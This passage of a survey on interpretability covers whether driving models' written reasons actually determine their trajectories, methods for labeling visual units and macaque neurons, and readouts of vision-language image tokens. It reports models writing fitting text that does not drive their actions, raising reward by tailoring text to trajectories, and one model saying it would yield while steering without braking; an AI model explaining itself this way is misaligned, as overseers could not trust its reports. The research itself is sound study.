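| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

Removing the text moved AutoVLA's trajectory more than changing the decision in it. Replacing the text with meaningless tokens of the same length also had a larger effect than changing the decision (0.44 metres), so AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some normal text in that position than on having the right decision there. ORION, tested on a different dataset, passes a summary vector to its planner instead of the text, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to both changes of decision, and the larger of the two effects was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the images.

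That comparison may understate the text's effect, because losing all camera images is an extreme change. A better comparison would be with how far the trajectory would have to move to carry out the new decision. An average distance also doesn't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text described.

A small change in trajectory after the text is edited can be good driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the text is edited to say that the path is clear, the car should not follow the text. The original text would still be an incomplete account of what determined the trajectory, since the images could override it.

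### Rewarding agreement between text and action

NVIDIA addresses contradictions with a reward during training. The model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene, and training makes the pairs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts. The first is for a safe, smooth trajectory close to the expert's. For the second, a large model grades how well the reason matches the reference reason, from 0 to 5. For the third, a program converts the trajectory into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left" and compares them with the manoeuvre in the text. This part of the reward is 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't find a manoeuvre in the text.

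According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this training improved the consistency between text and action by 37%. But the program checks only whether the text matches the manoeuvre. If the car brakes, "slow down for the cyclist" and "slow down for the red light" get the same score. The grade does cover the reason, but it measures how well that reason matches an observer's, not whether it is what made the car brake.

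Foutter and colleagues extended the reward to the steps in between. Their own planner first describes the scene, then justifies a move, names the manoeuvre and finally outputs a trajectory. They check five pairs:

- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the named manoeuvre
- the named manoeuvre and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

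The last check is meant to catch a trajectory that fits the name of the manoeuvre but not the reason given for it. A small vision-language model called Pinocchio estimates the probability c that a pair is consistent. It learned this from the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the check. The reward is essentially

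−(trajectory error) + Σ log c,

summed over the five pairs. A pair that Pinocchio considers 90% likely to be consistent costs only 0.1, and one it considers 10% likely costs 2.3, so a single glaring contradiction outweighs several small doubts.

Foutter and colleagues trained versions of the planner on American roads with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Trajectory error (m) | All five checks passed | Description fits scene | Trajectory fits named manoeuvre |
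|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Reward for matching reference reasons | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

The most accurate version failed at least one check in more than half of the scenes. Pinocchio reduced this to 38.6% of scenes, but its trajectory error was 3.7% larger. Accuracy and consistency conflict only partly, because rewarding accuracy alone also made the text more consistent than imitation had. Gemini both taught Pinocchio and judged the final results, so part of the improvement may come from text that suits Gemini.

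Foutter and colleagues expected consistency to help mainly in rare situations. They had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 pictures, and counted how often the text and the trajectory were both appropriate. They were in 7.6% of cases for the version with Pinocchio and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of only about two pictures. All the models failed in more than nine cases out of ten. When a cyclist appeared, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking.

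### Why agreement can arise without influence

Foutter and colleagues define an ideal case in which each step depends only on the step before it. The scene determines the description, the description determines the justification, and so on up to the trajectory. A model that works this way would pass all five checks, provided the checker makes no mistakes. But they point out that passing the checks does not prove this, because a model can compute the trajectory without using the text.

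This is because the reward depends only on the finished pair of text and trajectory. A model that decides how to drive from the images and separately writes a fitting sentence earns the same rewards as one that drives according to its sentence, provided both produce the same pairs in every training scene. Training therefore does not favour the second model. A model can also raise its reward by adjusting its text to fit a trajectory it would have chosen anyway.

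Changing the images and the text separately would tell the two models apart. In an invented example, a pedestrian is crossing and both models originally write "Stop for the pedestrian".

| Images | Text given to the planner | Model that drives from the images | Model that drives from its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian | "Continue, the road is clear" | Stops | Continues |
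| Pedestrian erased | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Continues | Stops |

The text in the last row has to stay fixed for the test to distinguish the two models. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects, they let the models write new text. In this example, both models would then write "Continue" and continue.

Their edits to the text correspond to the second row and offer some indirect evidence about rewards. The released Alpamayo-R1 that they tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to changed decisions, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the text's influence. Yet Alpamayo-1.5 matched its own stated direction no more often than Alpamayo-R1 did, so text can have more influence on a model's driving without matching it more often.

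### Making the stated decision bind the planner

Zhang and colleagues designed Commit2Drive to make the planner depend on the stated decision. The language model chooses "stop", "slow", "keep" or "accelerate" and adds a target, such as a speed of 4 m/s or a stop within 16 metres. The model's own object detectors supply facts about the scene that rule out unsafe or illegal choices. A small network then turns the decision, the target and the current speed into a code for the planner. The network receives no internal state from the language model, so the code cannot convey an intention that the language model did not state.

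The planner still has its own information about the scene, however, and could ignore the code. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary training on expert drives does nothing to prevent this. Let x be a scene, c(x) the expert's decision in it, and P(x, c) the trajectory that the planner produces for decision c. Training only ever compares P(x, c(x)) with the expert's trajectory. Now define a second planner,

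P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x)),

which produces the trajectory for the expert's decision whatever decision it receives. It has exactly the same training error as the first. If every red light in the data comes with the decision "stop" and a stopping car, a planner can learn to stop at red lights without using the word.

The solution is to show the planner several decisions for the same scene. A program keeps the expert's path but changes the speed along it to create one trajectory for stopping, one for slowing and so on. It discards those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. On average, 2.7 trajectories remain per scene, and the planner can determine which one to produce only from the decision.

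On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's plan differed from its stated decision on 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision on recorded scenes, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, while MindDrive's did so 27–30% of the time.

A version trained without the alternative trajectories still produced plans that agreed with its stated decisions on 75% of frames. But when decisions were forced, its trajectories followed all of them on only 32.4% of frames, compared with 99.0% for the full version. Measuring only agreement would have greatly overestimated how much the stated decision affected the trajectory.

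The link between text and manoeuvre also has to hold for text the model writes itself. SimLingo, another driving model, had learned from simulated alternatives to obey outside instructions, and it followed them 94–100% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the decision in its own commentary, the trajectory followed the new decision in only 32% of cases on average.

Commit2Drive constrains the car's speed but not its steering. The planner has learned to follow this constraint, but it isn't guaranteed to. The constraint also applies to only one plan at a time. The car replans at every step, so what it did over the next few seconds still differed from the stated decision, such as "slow down", on 52.4% of frames.

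The method also makes the plan follow the stated decision, but it does not ensure that the stated reason led to that decision. If Commit2Drive states "stop", the forced decisions are good evidence that this word determined the plan, but they do not show that a red light led to the word. The language model receives facts about the scene as short sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego", so an investigator could change "red" to "green" and see whether the decision changes.

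## Describing what single units in a visual system respond to

The reason a driving model gives applies to one moment on one road. Other methods describe part of a network, usually a single unit, and the description has to hold for every picture the network might receive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that yields one number per input, such as a neuron or a fixed weighted sum of neurons. Finding a unit labeled "snow" in the wolf classifier would have been a good reason to test the classifier on huskies in snow.

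Most labels are made the same way. Researchers run many pictures through the network and collect the ones that excite a unit most. A person or a program describes what these pictures share, and the researchers then test the description on other pictures. The resulting label describes what the unit responds to, not a particular scene, whereas the system in *Can neurons speak?* (2026) uses the recorded activity of biological neurons to describe what is in view at that moment.

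### Three early ways to choose the words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, chose labels from a fixed list of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to whole scenes. They had a collection of pictures, Broden, with markings that show where each concept appears. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and computed the intersection over union (IoU) with each concept:

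IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these holds).

If a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 30,000 and the two areas share 4,000, the IoU is 4,000 / 36,000, or 11%. Each unit received the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU was above 4%. This threshold is low because two areas of equal size pass it when they share 8% of their pixels.

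Bau and colleagues also mixed the units of one layer at random, without losing any information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units are therefore easier to label than random mixtures of them. But the program could only assign concepts that were in Broden. It labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their program, MILAN, represents a unit by the 15 pictures that excite it most, with the active regions highlighted. People wrote down what the regions had in common for 20,000 units, and a captioning network learned from their answers. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the regions E:

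pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. Suppose the regions show splashing water and, with made-up numbers, "objects" has a probability of 0.10 both for these regions and for any unit, while "splashes of water" has a probability of 0.05 for these regions and 0.001 for any unit. An ordinary captioner would pick "objects" because it is more probable for these regions. The mutual information is 0 for "objects" and log 50, or about 3.9, for "splashes of water", so MILAN ranks the specific phrase higher.

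In practice, MILAN multiplies the second term by 0.2, because the full penalty on common wording also discourages words like "the" and produces clumsy sentences. The splashes description still scores higher in this example, but only narrowly, at −1.61 versus −1.84. On unfamiliar material, MILAN made obvious mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions.

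*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without annotators. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a text that fits it. The method computes how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each test picture. For each unit, it then chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across those pictures, giving more weight to pictures that excite the unit. Labeling five layers of a standard network took four minutes. In a check of 500 random units, the labels were a good match for 65.5%.

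All three programs are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use them as baselines.

### A grass unit with the label "dog"

Suppose a unit responds to grass, and researchers test it on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which contain grass. The 15 pictures that activate it most are close-ups of animals surrounded by grass, 12 on lawns and 3 in meadows, and 14 show a dog. Someone asked what these pictures share could easily answer "dog". The table compares this label with three others, again using made-up numbers. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit. Recall is the share of pictures activating the unit that fit the label. The IoU here counts whole pictures instead of pixels.

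| Label | Top 15 pictures it fits | All pictures it fits | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 14 | 80 (40 on grass) | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| grass | 15 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| lawn | 12 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| plant | 15 | 300 | 33% | 100% | 33% |

Over all 1,000 pictures, "dog" is the worst of the four descriptions, because the unit doesn't respond to half of the pictures of dogs, and 60 of the pictures it does respond to contain no dog. Judged only by the pictures that activate the unit most, "dog" is nearly as good as "grass" and better than "lawn".

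Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found this error in real labels. They had a vision-language model label units of its own image encoder from the pictures that activated each unit most, and compared these labels with ones from a second method that doesn't use those pictures. They examined 300 units for which the two labels differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For one unit, the label from the top pictures was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the second method's label described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries.

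With a heat map over the pictures showing where each unit was active, the top-picture label named an animal and the other label named a background for 125 of the 300 InternVL3 units. When Ferrando and colleagues instead hid everything outside the active regions, the number fell to 19. These units were selected from cases where the two labels disagreed, so the figures are not overall error rates, but they do suggest that much of the problem comes from letting the labeler see the animal.

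Hiding the dog in a picture doesn't always lead to the right description of a unit. Hernandez and colleagues found a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Both "dog" and "grass" are wrong labels for it, but you can't tell this from the pictures that activate it most, because none of them show grass without animals.

### What each score can miss

Researchers have often scored labels by showing people the pictures that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so "plant" would get a perfect score for the grass unit. A better method is to predict the unit's activation on each picture from the label alone and correlate the predictions with the real activations. However, the predictor is usually another model, which may fail to detect the grass in a picture and so lower the score of a correct label.

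*CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to produce pictures from a label, which avoids having to find pictures that fit an unusual one. It then checks whether they excite the unit more than ordinary control pictures do. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture excites the unit more than a control picture, with ties counting half. Suppose the grass unit is either on or off, and a tenth of the controls contain grass. If the generator puts 70% of its dogs on grass, "dog" gets a fairly high AUC of 0.80. "Grass" gets 0.95, and so does "lawn", because every picture of a lawn contains grass. The score doesn't show that "lawn" is too narrow, because the label doesn't lead the generator to draw other kinds of grassland, such as meadows.

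Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for such blind spots. They used units paired with a correct concept and labels marking which inputs contained it. In one test they deleted half of these labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows the share of units for which each score did so, averaged over several vision and language networks.

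| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (people judge the top pictures) | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in mean activation, also in *CoSy* | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

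Only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU and correlation. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were drawn from those that most excite the unit, a common way to save effort. Most failures came from concepts that are rare in the data, and the concepts behind real units are often rare. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a failing score alone, and that scores based only on generated pictures will always favour narrow labels because they leave out all the other pictures that should excite the unit.

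### Labels from experiments

A researcher who suspects that a unit labeled "dog" responds to grass can replace the lawn in a picture with tiles and measure the activation again. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of work in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model (GPT-4V) that writes small programs to fetch the pictures that activate a unit most, generate new ones, edit them and measure the activations. It uses the results to revise its hypothesis until it settles on a label.

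"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tested MAIA's labels on 85 artificial units built from an object detector, so that the right answer was known. Some units responded to either of two things, and others responded to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges found MAIA's label closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than a human expert's in 53%. But MAIA still needed supervision, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few pictures, and the image editor sometimes failed to make the change MAIA had requested.

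Agents of this type are still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools to find which visual attributes a model relies on, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a compact version up to 25 rounds of experiments to label a unit.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) is one of two simpler methods from that year. It uses a small language model to propose a concept, generates five pictures of it, and feeds the unit's average activation back to the language model, which then proposes a better concept. After ten rounds, the language model also tries a broader concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the starting list gave "pool table", but the search found that "weightlifting" excited the unit more.

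Averaged over six networks, LINE reached an AUC of 0.95 on the *CoSy* test, while CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on the same networks. LINE's result is less impressive than it looks, because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the unit, which is almost exactly what the test measures, and the test can't detect labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report how well each unit's activations correlate with another model's ratings of how well the unit's label fits each picture. For LINE's labels, this correlation was only 0.03 to 0.08. Noise in the ratings lowers the figure for every method, but on the two networks trained to recognize places, LINE still fell behind the method of *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which uses a language model to merge captions of the top pictures.

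The second method that Ferrando and colleagues used for comparison is called steering. Their units are directions in the image encoder's activations, which they found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. They give the encoder a blank white picture and add a multiple of one direction w to the activation h at every position,

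h → h + αw,

where α sets the strength. Then they ask the language model attached to the encoder what it sees. If w encodes branches, the answer should be about branches, and no dog or bird can creep in from the top pictures.

For Gemma 3, a picture generated from a steering label excited the unit more than a random picture did in 67.5% of cases, compared with 79.1% for labels from top pictures with heat maps. Showing the model the top pictures while steering it gave the best result, 83.8%. Steering alone probably does worse partly because it shows how the language model interprets a unit's activity, whereas the score measures what causes that activity.

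### Whether the network uses what the label names

A label can correctly describe what excites a unit even if the unit hardly affects the network's output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as best explained, only 64% of the texts that fit the label excited the neuron, and the label fit only half of the texts that excited it. When they intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the concepts in the labels influenced the model's behaviour through those neurons.

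GPT-2 XL is an old model that doesn't process pictures, so the exact figures don't carry over to vision, but the causal objection still applies. A network can spread "grass" over many units, so switching off one of them may change very little, even if its label is perfect. Steering offers some causal evidence, because it shows that a unit can influence what the language model writes. But researchers choose how strongly to activate the unit and test it on a blank picture, so it may still contribute almost nothing when the model describes a real meadow.

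An experiment with MAIA suggests that labels can still be useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues took a network that classified four dog breeds and had learned from pictures in which each breed usually appeared with its own type of background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's last-layer units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier that used only these 22 units was right for 83.7% of test pictures with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. The descriptions therefore contained information about the units, although the experiment doesn't show how much the original network had relied on each one.

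### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied the recipe to biological neurons, 438 in area V1 and 205 in area V4 of macaque monkeys. V1 is an early stage of visual processing in the cortex, and V4 is an intermediate one. The recordings came from monkeys looking at natural images. Because a monkey can't look at a million pictures, the study uses a "digital twin", a neural network that has learned to predict each neuron's response to any picture.

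The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and for each neuron Lad and colleagues took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a long caption for each one, detailed enough for someone to redraw it. It then read the 15 captions, without the pictures, and condensed them into a one-paragraph hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. Lad and colleagues used captions for this step because vision-language models are poor at comparing many pictures at once. To check the captions, they had an image generator redraw the pictures from them, and the results resembled the originals far more than they resembled unrelated pictures.

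One V4 hypothesis described a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye. Hypotheses for V1 were mostly about edges, stripes and contrast. Many neurons fire steadily at rest, and some pictures suppress this activity. For these neurons, 166 in V4 and 343 in V1, Gemini wrote a second hypothesis from the 15 pictures with the lowest predicted responses.

To test each hypothesis, Gemini turned it into 15 varied prompts, and Imagen 4.0 generated a picture from each. Because the hypotheses were unreliable about position and angle, a program rotated, shifted and rescaled every picture to find the version with the strongest predicted effect. The twin then predicted the neuron's response. The table gives the share of neurons for which the predicted response to the best picture was in the top or bottom 5% or 1% of responses to the 1.2 million photographs. The baseline applies the same search to random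 photographs.

| | Extreme 5% | Baseline | Extreme 1% | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activation | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The baseline probably makes the descriptions look better than they are. By chance, at least one of 15 random photographs should land in the top 5% for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotating or shifting. The reported baseline is only 8.8%, so it presumably reflects a typical random photograph and not the best of 15. For the top 1%, the chance level is about 14%, so the 84.4% in V4 is still strong evidence that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to. The evidence for suppression in V1 is less convincing because 56.6% in the bottom 5% is about chance level, though 47.8%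 in the bottom 1% is well above it.

Like all scores based on generated pictures, the test can also pass a hypothesis that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to any dark round spot, pictures of glossy eyes will excite it, and the hypothesis that it responds to eyes will pass. Lad and colleagues also point out that reaching the top 5% is a weaker result than matching the 15 photographs that the hypothesis came from.

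### Features without words

Ordinary language may be too imprecise to fully describe V1 neurons. Neuroscientists have long described them with a formula, the Gabor function, which specifies a small striped patch by a few numbers, such as the angle and width of the stripes. Words like "diagonal" and "thin" are less exact. A neuron that prefers stripes at 37 degrees may hardly respond to stripes at 60 degrees, though both are diagonal. In the activation test, the program tried rotations through the full circle, so the search supplied the exact angle, and the 96.1% score for V1 reflects both the text and the search.

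For each pair of neurons, Lad and colleagues also measured how similarly the two neurons' pictures activated the whole set of neurons. These similarities correlated between the original photographs and the generated pictures at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1, so translating the pictures into language lost more information in V1.

They offer several explanations for the weak results on suppression in V1. A neuron may be suppressed in many unrelated ways, which a single description can't cover. People also rarely write about exact angles and stripe widths, so the models may have seen few such descriptions in training, and image generators may not follow them. It would be clear that language itself is the problem only if better models still failed.

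Artificial networks present the same difficulty. Bau and colleagues had people judge labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, counting only units that people could describe consistently. The judges accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last of five layers but only 37% in the first, where units respond mostly to colours and textures. Part of this gap was due to Broden's short list of textures, but a labeler free to use any English words may still name an object, such as "crosswalk", when the unit responds to a pattern found on crosswalks. A formula or a few example pictures would describe such units better than a sentence.

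### The twin is not the monkey

In the macaque study, Lad and colleagues used the twin both to select the photographs and to evaluate the generated pictures, so a hypothesis can describe the twin accurately and still be wrong about the neuron. They kept only neurons whose average responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4, so the twin may explain as little as 16% of the variation in those responses. This left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4, and the excluded V4 neurons may well be harder to describe.

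The models also learned from similar pictures. The V4 twin is built on a network trained on ImageNet, the collection that supplied the 1.2 million photographs, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. Features common in such photographs are easy for all of these models to caption, draw and predict, so their outputs can agree without correctly describing the monkey's neurons. Shared training data can't explain the whole result, because the random photographs went through the same twin and did much worse. But the descriptions might not hold for drawings or microscope images.

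Earlier animal experiments have confirmed predictions from similar twins, which is somewhat reassuring. Lad and colleagues still call direct validation an essential next step, which would mean showing the generated pictures to the monkeys and recording from the actual neurons.

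## Reading a vision-language model's image representation directly into words

To find out why a vision-language model called a particular yellow taxi orange, people need to know what the model represented about that taxi, and unit labels are not enough to show this. They can ask the model more questions, but its expectations about taxis also affect its answers. Several recent methods instead turn the model's representation of the picture into words without waiting for an answer.

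### How a picture becomes a row of tokens

The image encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and computes an activation for each. A connecting network converts these activations into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers the same length as the lists that represent words in the language model (2,560 in Qwen3-VL-4B). The language model, or decoder, receives the visual tokens in a row along with the words of the question.

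Everything the decoder can get from the picture comes through these tokens, and they are complete before it writes anything. Because they have the same format as words, researchers can also compare them with words directly. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, do this with a tool called EmbedLens. It computes the cosine similarity between a visual token h and the list of numbers e for each word in the vocabulary,

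similarity = (h · e) / (|h| |e|),

and returns the most similar words. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In a toy version with two numbers per list, a visual token (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 to "taxi" at (3, 1), 0.95 to "yellow" at (1, 1) and 0 to "road" at (−1, 2). One token can therefore match both an object and its colour. When Fan and colleagues squeezed an object into a single patch, its token often did encode the object's identity, colour and shape together.

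In several models, EmbedLens found the names of objects in the image tokens before the decoder had processed those tokens. The test was lenient, because a name counted as found if it was among the top five words for any token in the image. An image with 500 tokens therefore gives each object's name 2,500 chances to match.

About 40% of the tokens carried no information about the picture and were nearly identical for every image. Two groups of them were closest to the word fragments "igh" and "jav". Removing these two groups from LLaVA-1.5 barely changed its average test score (52.7 before, 52.8 after). Such tokens have to be discarded before the rest are read as words, because otherwise a patch of sky may be labelled with a meaningless fragment like "jav".

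### Running one token through the rest of the model

The nearest word is a crude readout because the decoder normally processes a token through dozens of layers before producing a word. In each layer, a mechanism called attention also lets tokens take in information from other tokens. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes one token's activation at a chosen layer and runs it through the remaining layers without access to any other token. The model's usual last step then gives a probability for every word.

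An older method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue, so some of the resulting text can come from that prompt. iLens rules this out, but it does not undo the exchange of information between tokens in earlier layers, so a token from the taxi's door may already contain information about the street.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether the right word was among the top ten for at least one of an object's tokens, and averaged the results over all layers. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens succeeded in 54.7% of cases across five tasks, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes and 4.1% for the nearest-word method. iLens did best on the shapes of simple objects (77.6%) and worst on non-spatial relations between objects (18.9%). The nearest-word method's results depended heavily on the model. For objects in photographs, it scored 11.1% on Qwen3-VL-8B but 39.1%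 on Show-o2-7B.

A word from iLens shows what the later layers can extract from a token in isolation. In normal use, the decoder never processes a token alone, so these layers may extract something different when the model answers a question. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues edited activations so that iLens would return a different word, then put them back into the ordinary model with attention restored. In OmniGen2, with pictures of single objects, these edits achieved about half of the largest possible shift from the old word to the new one, compared with less than a tenth for the best alternative.

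### Turning the decoder into a probe

A linear probe is the standard tool for finding information in activations. Researchers collect activations from pictures with known labels and train a weighted sum of them to predict the label. A probe for "yellow" needs labeled examples of yellow things and can't recognize blue ones.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, take the weights from the decoder instead, since it has already learned to answer questions such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" If the question stays fixed, the decoder's output depends only on the visual tokens. The relationship is complicated, but near any given picture a linear function can approximate it, much as a straight line approximates a short piece of a curve.

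Their method, DaP for short, averages the tokens that cover an object into one list of numbers, v. It then calculates how much each number in the decoder's output would change if each number in v changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix. Averaging the matrices from a few sample pictures gives J, and the score of a word t for a new object is

z(t) = w(t) · b + w(t) · J(v − v₀).

Here v₀ is the average of v over the sample pictures, b is the decoder's average output for them, and w(t) is the list of numbers the model uses to convert its output into a score for the word t. The first term is the same for every object, so it acts as a bias. The second term measures how this object differs from the average one and converts that difference into a preference for certain words.

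This bias turned out to be too strong. In the colour probe, the bias alone made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red" whatever the object, partly because of the colours in the sample pictures. This gives "blue" a lead of log 33, or about 3.5 points. If a red car gives "red" a lead of 2 points in the second term, the probe still returns "blue" unless the bias is removed. For this reason, de Senneville and colleagues set b to zero.

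But without b, the probe also returned correct answers in Chinese and words that do not answer the question, such as "taxi" for a question about colour. Using b as a filter solved this. Answers about attributes can come only from the 200 words with the highest bias scores, and names of objects only from the top 5,000. The decoder's bias towards likely answers no longer affects the ranking, but it still determines which words can appear.

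### How well the readout works

The table shows how often each method picked the correct concept out of four for objects in photographs. The model is Qwen3-VL-4B, and the trained probe and DaP each had 16 sample pictures per concept.

| | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word (EmbedLens) | 51.7% | 64.5% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Trained probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
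| DaP | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Full model | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

A probe trained on only sixteen pictures tends to pick up the most prominent information in the tokens, which is what the object is. Its result for colour is therefore weak evidence of what a probe trained on thousands of examples could do. Unlike a trained probe, DaP can also name colours that were absent from its sample pictures. It chose correctly among 27 such colours 51.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the full model.

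The trained probe did better than the model itself on object names, so it must have used information that the model's answers did not fully reflect. de Senneville and colleagues point out that DaP is meant to match the model's answers, including the wrong ones. On colour, DaP agreed with the model on 73.8% of objects, compared with 54.5% for the trained probe. On names, however, the trained probe agreed more often (81.5% against 75.0%). Deriving a readout from the decoder evidently doesn't guarantee the closest match to it.

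When DaP could choose from all the words that passed the filter, its first choice for an attribute exactly matched the model's word only about a third of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "vehicle" for "car", but a linear function also misses much of what the decoder does. Close to the decoder's output, small changes to the tokens have hardly any effect until the answer suddenly changes, so the rates of change there are unreliable. Calculating them one layer earlier raised average accuracy on the four kinds of attribute from 61.9% to 75.5%.

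Averaging the tokens also assumes that every part of the object contributes equally to the answer, which is doubtful for a taxi with a yellow body and a black roof. The open-ended version can only return single vocabulary entries, so a phrase like "riding a horse" has to be tested with its own yes-or-no question.

### Editing the tokens

To test whether the information in the tokens affects the model's answers, de Senneville and colleagues changed the tokens and asked the model about the picture again. To turn a yellow taxi pink, for example, they compute the direction

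δ = Jᵀ(w(pink) − w(yellow))

and add it to every token that covers the taxi. In the main test, the added list of numbers was as long as the object's average token, which is a large change. The questions were worded differently from those used to build the probe.

The model then gave the intended colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 256 pictures per colour. For object names, DaP succeeded in 43.8% of cases and the best other method in 28.0%. The nearest-word method had read colours correctly about half the time, but editing with its directions produced the intended colour in only 6.8% of cases, which shows that a direction that works for reading a feature can be nearly useless for changing it.

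The edits also affected answers to indirect questions. After de Senneville and colleagues removed "blurry" from a moving taxi, the model answered that the car had stopped. When they changed a wooden dock to glass, it answered that the water was visible through the floor. Side effects were fairly rare. When the edits were weakened until they succeeded 40% of the time, changing a yes-or-no attribute also changed the object's name in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe.

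These results are good evidence that the decoder is sensitive to the directions DaP finds, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them for unedited pictures. DaP computes each direction from the decoder's rates of change, so moving along it alters the answer efficiently by design, whether or not real yellow and pink taxis differ along it. In another experiment, de Senneville and colleagues made pixel changes, invisible to people, to a photograph of an intact dress so that its tokens moved towards "damaged". Models then described visible wear on the dress.

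### When the answer is worse than the representation

If a model makes poor use of the information in its image tokens, its answers will show less than it represents. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported early evidence of this. Models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped, although linear probes could recover the answer from their image encoders.

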